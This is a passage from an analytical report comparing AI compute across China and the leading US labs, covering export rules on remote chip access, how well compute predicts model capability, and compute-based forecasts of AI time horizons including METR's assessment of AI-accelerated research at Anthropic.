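Comparing data centers by power alone would make China look much closer to the US in compute than it is. Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, but it has only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. China's abundant electricity therefore makes up for only part of its disadvantage in chips.

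Horinger is also a small part of China's total. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two sites, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. In its November revision, Epoch AI put Wuhu well below Horinger. China's compute seems to be spread over many modest sites, though a satellite search can miss some.

### Rented chips and the November rule

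Renting compute abroad is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk simulated a range of sizes for known projects, such as an Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. It asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that if providers track this figure, they don't publish it.

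The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data center doesn't seem to prevent large training runs, because training depends on fast connections among the chips and the distance to the engineers hardly matters. ChinaTalk disagrees, and doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for such runs because of the delay. The reader who found the government speech also objected to ChinaTalk's reasoning, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

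US export controls originally restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already providing this much have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions.

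Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The rule's limit is tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing one customer's work among connected buildings. The rule also requires a license for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts commercial recommender systems, even though the same chips can train a language model. An operator would need a license to switch the chips to training one, but a satellite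 image wouldn't show the change.

The rule may improve the US government's count but make public counts worse. Data centers must now investigate who owns and controls their customers, which is close to what ChinaTalk had called for. But they don't have to publish the results, and Chinese customers have a new reason to rent compute in small amounts from unconnected companies.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

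Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Labs almost never say how much a given loss of compute would slow them down, so the estimate is useful even though it is secondhand.

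If every release took the same amount of computation and only compute limited the pace, a doubling of the time between releases would mean that overseas chips provide half of Moonshot's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that the overseas share for China as a whole is 36%, and losing that share would stretch six months to a little over nine. Moonshot may depend on foreign chips more than most, or it may expect to get less out of the domestic chips that replaced them. It could also keep to its schedule by training smaller models, so its forecast reflects a choice about quality as well as a limit on speed.

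iFlytek has given a smaller number for a different change. The US has barred it from buying advanced American chips since 2019, and it says that using domestic ones adds about three months to the development of a model. Both statements suggest that losing American chips would delay a Chinese lab by months, not years.

### Three months behind

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, based on scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index was longer, at almost ten months, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model in December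 2024.

Measured in time, the compute gap is far longer than the gap between models. The world's stock of AI chips was roughly tripling each year, so it passed 2.8 million H100e about 20 months before the end of 2025. If model progress depended only on national chip totals, Chinese models would be closer to two years behind than three months.

Part of this puzzle comes from comparing countries' total compute rather than the compute needed for one training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 100,000 H100s for a few weeks, and China has many times that number. Having fewer chips mostly limits how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many users they can serve, and benchmark scores don't directly measure either.

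More efficient methods may explain some of the rest. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, which has 750 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network), match models with two to three trillion. The chip shortage gives Chinese labs a strong reason to develop such methods. But American labs can copy a published method and run it on more chips, so efficiency alone would not keep the gap small for long.

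There is more direct evidence for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on its rivals' outputs. Distillation also fits the pattern of models that follow closely but rarely lead, since it works best when there is a stronger model to copy.

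The evidence that Moonshot, at least, used American chips is also strong. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, by joining Nvidia Blackwell servers across data centers, because no single supplier had enough. Semafor reports that it "stitched together" capacity from multiple cloud providers. The US Commerce Department is investigating whether firms like Moonshot have access to advanced American chips (Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). If the reports are right, Moonshot didn't train Kimi K3 on Huawei chips, so Huawei's 25-fold disadvantage has little bearing on the model.

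Some Chinese companies claim to train large models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The number is believable because Horinger alone has twice that many chips. However, a researcher quoted in the report on Kimi K3 called training frontier models on domestic chips difficult or impossible.

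Benchmarks probably make the trailing labs look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the lag on cyber tasks is about twice as long as on general indexes. All these comparisons also use public models, so they leave out anything stronger that American labs have not released. The scores still reflect some real capability. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

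Access to American chips and distillation seem the best supported of these explanations, because Chinese labs reportedly expect delays when they lose either one. Such forecasts deserve some caution, though. Fortune (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Kimi K3 for another six months.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could now grow to as much as nine months. If it stays near three months after Chinese labs have lost most of their rented chips, efficient methods will look much more important. If it grows, the cause will be hard to identify, because American labs tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. Both changes already affect GLM-5.5, and the new chip rule could delay its release into 2027.

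## Does a lab with more compute build more capable models?

Compute predicts capability well when one model uses a hundred or a thousand times more of it than another. The five leading labs' compute differs by less than a factor of three. Within that range, a lab's methods and even the timing of its releases seem to matter at least as much as its compute. The Chinese labs are only months behind with far fewer chips, which also suggests that other factors matter.

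### One model family at several sizes

Developers often release the same model in several sizes. This makes a fairly clean experiment, because the methods stay the same and little changes except the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. They fitted this equation:

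log(time horizon) = constant + β × log(training compute)

The logarithms mean that multiplying compute by a given factor always increases the time horizon by the same proportion. If β were 0.5, for example, 100 times the compute would give 10 times the time horizon, and another hundredfold increase would give another tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase in time horizon would therefore take far more compute than the last.

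Whitfill and colleagues fitted 30 data points, giving each combination of model family and benchmark (a standard test) its own constant. One shared β then explained about 91% of the remaining variation. Llama and Qwen models therefore gained about the same proportion from the same increase in compute, even though different companies built them with different methods.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, and extra compute helps less when it goes into a bigger network without more data. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula to calculate each model's prediction error from its size and amount of training data. They then calculated the least compute that could have achieved that error. With this adjusted compute, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation.

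The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the same flattening. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The Llama 3.1 models were trained on the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. Epoch AI gives the 8-billion-parameter model 115.4, the 70-billion model 125.5 and the 405-billion model 129.0. Scores therefore rise by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, and by under 5 between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. The smallest model's 90% interval runs from 104 to 121, though, so neither slope is precise.

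This is good evidence that compute improves models when nothing else changes, but it covers only two model families. Most of these time horizons are also estimates from benchmark scores. Only the Llama models were tested on the actual tasks, and Whitfill and colleagues say they ran that test less carefully than usual.

### Hundreds of models from different developers

Released models differ in their methods as well as their compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that about 100 public models from different families fit one general scaling law, provided the law allows some families to turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The larger these differences in efficiency, the less an outsider can learn about a model's ability from compute alone.

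*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. It separated the effects of training compute, release period and developer, and treated the remaining variation as specific to each model.

In their results, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a score by 0.79, so a model scoring 50% would be expected to score 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match a model at the 90th percentile.

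Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They base this figure on breaking down the difference in score between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models in the first and last periods of the data. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared improvements in method 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3. The model-specific part subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than predicted from its assumed compute.

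OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the analysis uses an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai that implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is almost certainly too high. It is more than four times Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model, including ones released a year and a half later. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them for about three months. A run four times larger would need at least 800,000 GPUs over the same period, more than OpenAI had.

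The main conclusion holds despite this error. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute and the slope stayed the same, more compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 gain. The model would also look much less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and still found that scale was the main driver at the frontier. But the range of 80% to 90% is too precise for a comparison of two models, one of which has a guessed compute figure. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the ten in the data made frontier progress look less dependent on scale.

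### Missing compute figures

Researchers can compare compute with capability only for models that have a compute estimate. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI considers notable have no such estimate, and that many of these are the newest leading models. None of the seven highest estimates is for an Anthropic model. Anthropic may train with less compute than its rivals, or outsiders may not know how much it uses.

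The missing models could bias the correlation in either direction. Leaving out models that are both very large and very capable narrows the data's range, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The relationship looks stronger than it is if the missing models did unusually well for their compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models and one of the best performers at the time. If most of the missing models resemble o1, published charts overstate how closely capability tracks compute.

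Some existing training compute figures are also unsuitable for this purpose because they were estimated from benchmark performance. Epoch AI uses this method when nothing better is available, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains. Comparing those figures with benchmark performance would be circular, so those models should be excluded first. The ECI doesn't add to this problem, because it is calculated without assuming any relationship between compute and capability.

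Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple chart of capability against compute overstates the effect of compute. Denain's data show the effect of better methods directly, since newer models beat older ones that had the same compute.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said they were Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. At 15% to 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 Blackwells would take two to five months to do that many calculations. That is a believable length for a training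 run, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

### The five leading labs

Rivals and investors mostly want to know whether the lab with the most chips will have the best model. The table shows each lab's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and its best model's ECI score at two dates.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | Best model, end of 2025 | Best model, mid-August 2026 |
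|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 |

At the end of 2025, the rankings of the five labs by compute and by capability were almost identical, with only Meta and SpaceXAI swapped. If compute had nothing to do with capability, the rankings would match at least that well about 4% of the time. By August 2026 Anthropic had gone from third to first, and the rankings matched less closely. A match at least that good would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The August comparison is arguably the fairer test, because models lag behind chips by months.

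The same two labs lead later rankings. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. A narrower test can rank labs very differently. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work, Anthropic's best model passed 10.8% of attempts, followed by Meta's with 6%, SpaceXAI's with 5%, OpenAI's with 4.8% and Google's with 3.2%. OpenAI and Google, the two labs with the most compute, came last, though the scores below Anthropic's are close together.

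**Anthropic** is the clearest case against ranking labs by compute alone. It had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and six months later it released the model with the highest score. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and each score could be off by about three points, but even a tie is notable given the gap in compute. In September, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1, and Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

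Anthropic may use its compute more efficiently, but the evidence for that is weak. Mertens and colleagues' analysis implies that Anthropic's models got about 9 times as much out of their compute as small developers' models did, compared with about 10 times for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. The standard errors are nearly as large as the effects, so the estimates are too uncertain to rank the three developers. Anthropic was also adding compute quickly in 2026, so the December figure understates how much it had when it finished Fable 5.

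**Meta** had a very weak model in 2025 for a lab with so much compute. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored no higher than the model the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released the previous December. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, a gain of almost 20 points in a year, while the frontier was advancing by about 14 points a year. Muse Spark was still roughly five months behind the leaders. Ranking Meta by its chips in 2025 would have greatly overestimated its models that year, and overestimated them less the next year.

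**SpaceXAI** has the least compute of the five but has put a lot of it into single training runs. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 scored 139.1 on the ECI, below the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had reached two months earlier. Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025, but by August 2026 Grok 4.6 was about six points behind. SpaceX now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the size of its data centers has become weak evidence of how capable its own models are.

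Five labs are too few, and their compute is too similar, to measure how strongly compute affects capability. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, that difference would raise a score of 80% to only about 85%. At the slopes for Llama 3.1, it would add 2 to 5 points on the ECI, where the error in a single score is about 3 points. Even if compute alone determined capability, the scores would often rank the labs in the wrong order.

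The table shows that a modest lead in compute doesn't guarantee a lead in capability. It can't show that compute is unimportant, because every lab in it had more than half a million H100e. The direction of causation is also unclear. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic sought more compute in response to fast-growing demand for its models. A good model brings in customers, whose money pays for chips, so compute and capability would be correlated even if the capable model came before the chips.

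### Most research compute goes to experiments

Final training runs account for a small share of R&D compute spending, from about 10% at OpenAI to 23% at MiniMax, so a chip purchase is weak evidence of how large a lab's next final training run will be. Epoch AI calculated the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing their disclosed R&D spending with the estimated training cost of models released about a quarter later. It estimated each training cost by dividing the model's training FLOP by a chip's useful speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

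Much of MiniMax's training compute went to its Hailuo video models. Leaving them out cuts its share to about 12%, which is probably a little too low because the matching research spending stays in the total. The small gap that remains is little evidence that a company behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders. Z.ai is also behind, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

The amount of compute used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to its capability. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Over the same period, though, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

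Labs use experiments to find out which methods work, so compute that never goes into a final training run still improves the model. Total R&D compute may therefore be a better indicator than training compute, though it is harder to link to any one release. The growth in R&D spending is also consistent with OpenAI's later return to larger runs with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI had predicted.

Labs also have a practical reason to keep single runs small relative to their fleets. You told Transformer that tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs them for users and experiments. The 100,000 Blackwells used for GPT-6 Astra amount to about 253,000 H100e, which is 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of the fleet it had by September.

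### About half of OpenAI's compute serves users

Since inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a count of its chips overstates its research capacity by about a factor of two. This matters less for tracking one lab over time, as long as the split changes slowly, but it can make comparisons between labs misleading. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic could have matched that by putting 73% of its compute into R&D. No public data show whether its share was close to that.

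Compute spent on serving users can also contribute to AI progress. Users pay for it, and the revenue helps fund the next purchase. A lab can also move much of this capacity to research, except for servers that a cloud company runs on its own account. Serving users and doing research increasingly involve the same kind of work, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers.

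Using more inference compute can also make a model more capable directly, since reasoning models usually do better when they run for longer on a problem. A lab with spare inference capacity can run its model for longer, or sell a "Pro" version that does so. Four of OpenAI's record scores on the ECI since GPT-5 came from Pro versions.

### Better methods reduce the compute needed

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3.5. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over roughly 20 months, or about 3.5 a year. Their annual rate is uncertain because almost all of the gain came between the first and second of their three periods.

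Compute savings are much larger for weaker models. In the same study, the compute a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Efficient methods have therefore done more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to advance the frontier.

OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. At these rates of improvement, 3.5 to 6 times a year, better methods make up that difference in about three months. They would take seven to ten months to make up OpenAI's much larger lead over SpaceXAI. A lab that finds a good method a few months before its rivals can cancel out a typical lead in compute for as long as it keeps the method to itself.

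Rivals usually catch up, and a method that every lab has adopted no longer gives any of them an advantage. The lab with more chips can then run the same method at a larger scale, and it can also test more ideas. Whitfill and colleagues even assume that compute for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress, though they admit that this is contestable. If they are even partly right, the objection is weaker, because many of the better methods resulted from earlier chip purchases.

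### Some uses of compute are worth more than others

Epoch AI has also published a critique of training compute as a measure of capability, written with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind. Google has an interest in how governments regulate large training runs, but the critique's examples are sound. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. It probably needed less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, and spending that extra compute on ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

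Training compute figures also leave out compute used by other models that contributed to the training. The usual count for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's main training phase. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Some of that apparent efficiency probably came from compute that OpenAI had paid for.

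Tools also make it harder to judge a model's capability from the compute behind it. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a model do more by connecting it to other software, without additional training.

Most of this is a bigger problem for counting the calculations in one training run than for counting a lab's chips. A lab's fleet includes the chips that trained the teacher model, generated the artificial data and gave o1 its long thinking time, so counting the fleet misses only the help from another company's models. But a chip count doesn't measure how well the lab uses its chips, which has mattered a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after them. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in chips doesn't explain the change.

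Reasoning training may not keep producing gains from so little compute. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, which is only possible from a small base. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of a lab's research compute, it can't grow faster than the lab's supply of chips, so further gains should depend on chip purchases much more than the first ones did.

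## Can compute purchases be used to forecast when AI will reach a given ability?

Chip purchases are a fairly good guide to how much compute the world will have in a year or two, but a much worse one to when AI will reach a particular ability. A detailed compute-based forecast that Whitfill and colleagues built in November 2025 implies that time horizons should double about every six months at the rate OpenAI was adding compute. A year later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. Part of the difference may come from AI helping with AI research, which the forecast assumes does not happen.

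### From an order to a date

A compute-based forecast starts with chip orders and estimates, in turn, how many chips will be working, what share of them will be used for R&D, how much effective compute they will provide, what ability this will produce, and when. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods, which gives the amount of compute older methods would have needed to produce the same model.

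Suppose a lab has 2 million H100e and orders 2 million more. If the new chips are all running within a year and half of the lab's compute still goes to R&D, its R&D compute doubles. If methods also improve 3.5-fold in that year, its effective compute grows sevenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%:

7^0.454 ≈ 2.4

If a lab's best model had a 10-hour time horizon and the lab doubled its R&D compute every year, its best model would therefore reach 24 hours after one year and 100 hours after about 2.6 years.

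That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If R&D compute grew by only 50% a year because chips arrived late, the lab would need 3.1 years. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would need only two years. An outsider can check whether the chips arrived, but can't observe improvements in methods the same way. The estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year has a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold, which is far wider than the error in any of the chip counts.

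If those counts put a lab's compute 50% too high, the forecast date would shift by only two or three months, because effective compute is growing so fast. An error in the growth rate would matter more because it compounds every year.

### The case that ability grows in step with compute

Whitfill and colleagues start with an equation for time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the training compute, and A is a multiplier for how good the algorithms are, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into time horizon. It follows that:

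growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more compute. Growth means the change in a quantity's logarithm, so halving the growth rate turns a tenfold increase into about a 3.2-fold increase.

A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which the multiplier A increases, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. A can grow at a steady rate only when these two effects balance:

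growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Combining the equations then gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizon. With γ at about 0.45 and λ/β estimated at 0.95 for OpenAI, time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. This is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, but two rising trends could match by coincidence. Tests on different sizes of Llama and Qwen models support a roughly constant γ but provide no evidence about λ and β.

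To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information had reported. Under those projections, compute grows at about its previous rate until around 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterward and that computation per dollar keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

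The delays would be even longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. The test on Llama and Qwen models showed some sign of diminishing returns, and allowing for them raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore much better evidence that a slowdown would matter than of when AI will be able to do one-month tasks.

### Time horizons have grown faster than compute

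METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

If time horizon and compute still grew at the same rate, compute would have to be growing tenfold a year, and none of the estimates is close to that. The last column of this table shows the doubling time that each rate of compute growth would imply.

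| Compute | Growth per year | Predicted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 5.7-fold | 4.8 months |
| OpenAI, 2025, from power | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI, 2025, from spending | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| World stock, late 2026 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| Needed to match METR's trend | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Anthropic's figure comes closest, but it comes from comparing estimates made by two different methods, and the company's compute spending has grown only about fourfold a year. The equation uses R&D compute, and OpenAI's probably grew more slowly than its total compute. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold in 2025. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the amount of R&D compute may have grown only about 2.3-fold.

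At the new pace, AI would reach one-month tasks far earlier than in either forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that would take 2.6 more doublings, or until about September 2027, so a compute slowdown after 2028 would come too late to delay it.

This result counts against the model's assumption that compute alone sets the pace. It doesn't test the prediction that slower compute growth would slow AI progress, because the big slowdown hasn't happened yet.

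### How much of the change comes from the test?

A time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses and how long people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers.

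METR has changed these tasks twice in 2026. In January it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. Models soon became too capable for the new set as well, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

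The doubling times of 3.6 and seven months therefore come from different tasks as well as different years. However, the new tasks probably didn't cause the faster trend. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took about 3.6 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Time horizons on the older tasks had also grown faster from around 2024.

Doubling times are also more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. It remains untested whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make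 the recorded times for those tasks too short and the real trend different from the estimate.

The new pace of progress may not apply outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in those fields, where a computer can check the answers. In one of METR's open-ended tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A forecast of when AI can fix software within a month shouldn't be used to predict when it can choose good research projects.

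### What could fill the difference?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is one possible source of a few years of rapid gains without tenfold growth in chips. While it still used little compute, labs could expand it much faster than their chip fleets.

AI may also be doing more of the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. An appendix to their paper adds labor as an input and gives it about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because the appendix counts only OpenAI's staff as labor, and that staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year.

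AI labor could grow much faster than that. But by the appendix's equation, research labor would have to grow about 165-fold a year to explain tenfold growth in time horizon with only fourfold growth in compute. AI assistance is very unlikely to have contributed that much by itself, so a combination of causes is more likely.

Leaving out AI labor also rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls limited compute the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that one might still happen. The disagreement is about how much better ideas can replace experiments. If an AI doing research can learn as much from ten well-chosen experiments as a human learns from a hundred, a lab's progress could speed up a lot with the chips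 it already has, and chip purchases would give little warning of it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI's contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

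METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

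This speed-up is about the same size as the change in doubling time from seven months to 3.6, which is also a factor of about 1.9. Both results show rapid progress, but one doesn't confirm the other because they start from different baselines. By the period that METR used for Anthropic, time horizons were already doubling faster than every seven months.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the 80% figure.

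In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI's share is below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labor. If compute doubled too, twice the labor would be enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to give its newly productive researchers more compute, and that METR's estimate of AI's contribution includes some of the progress that resulted from that compute.

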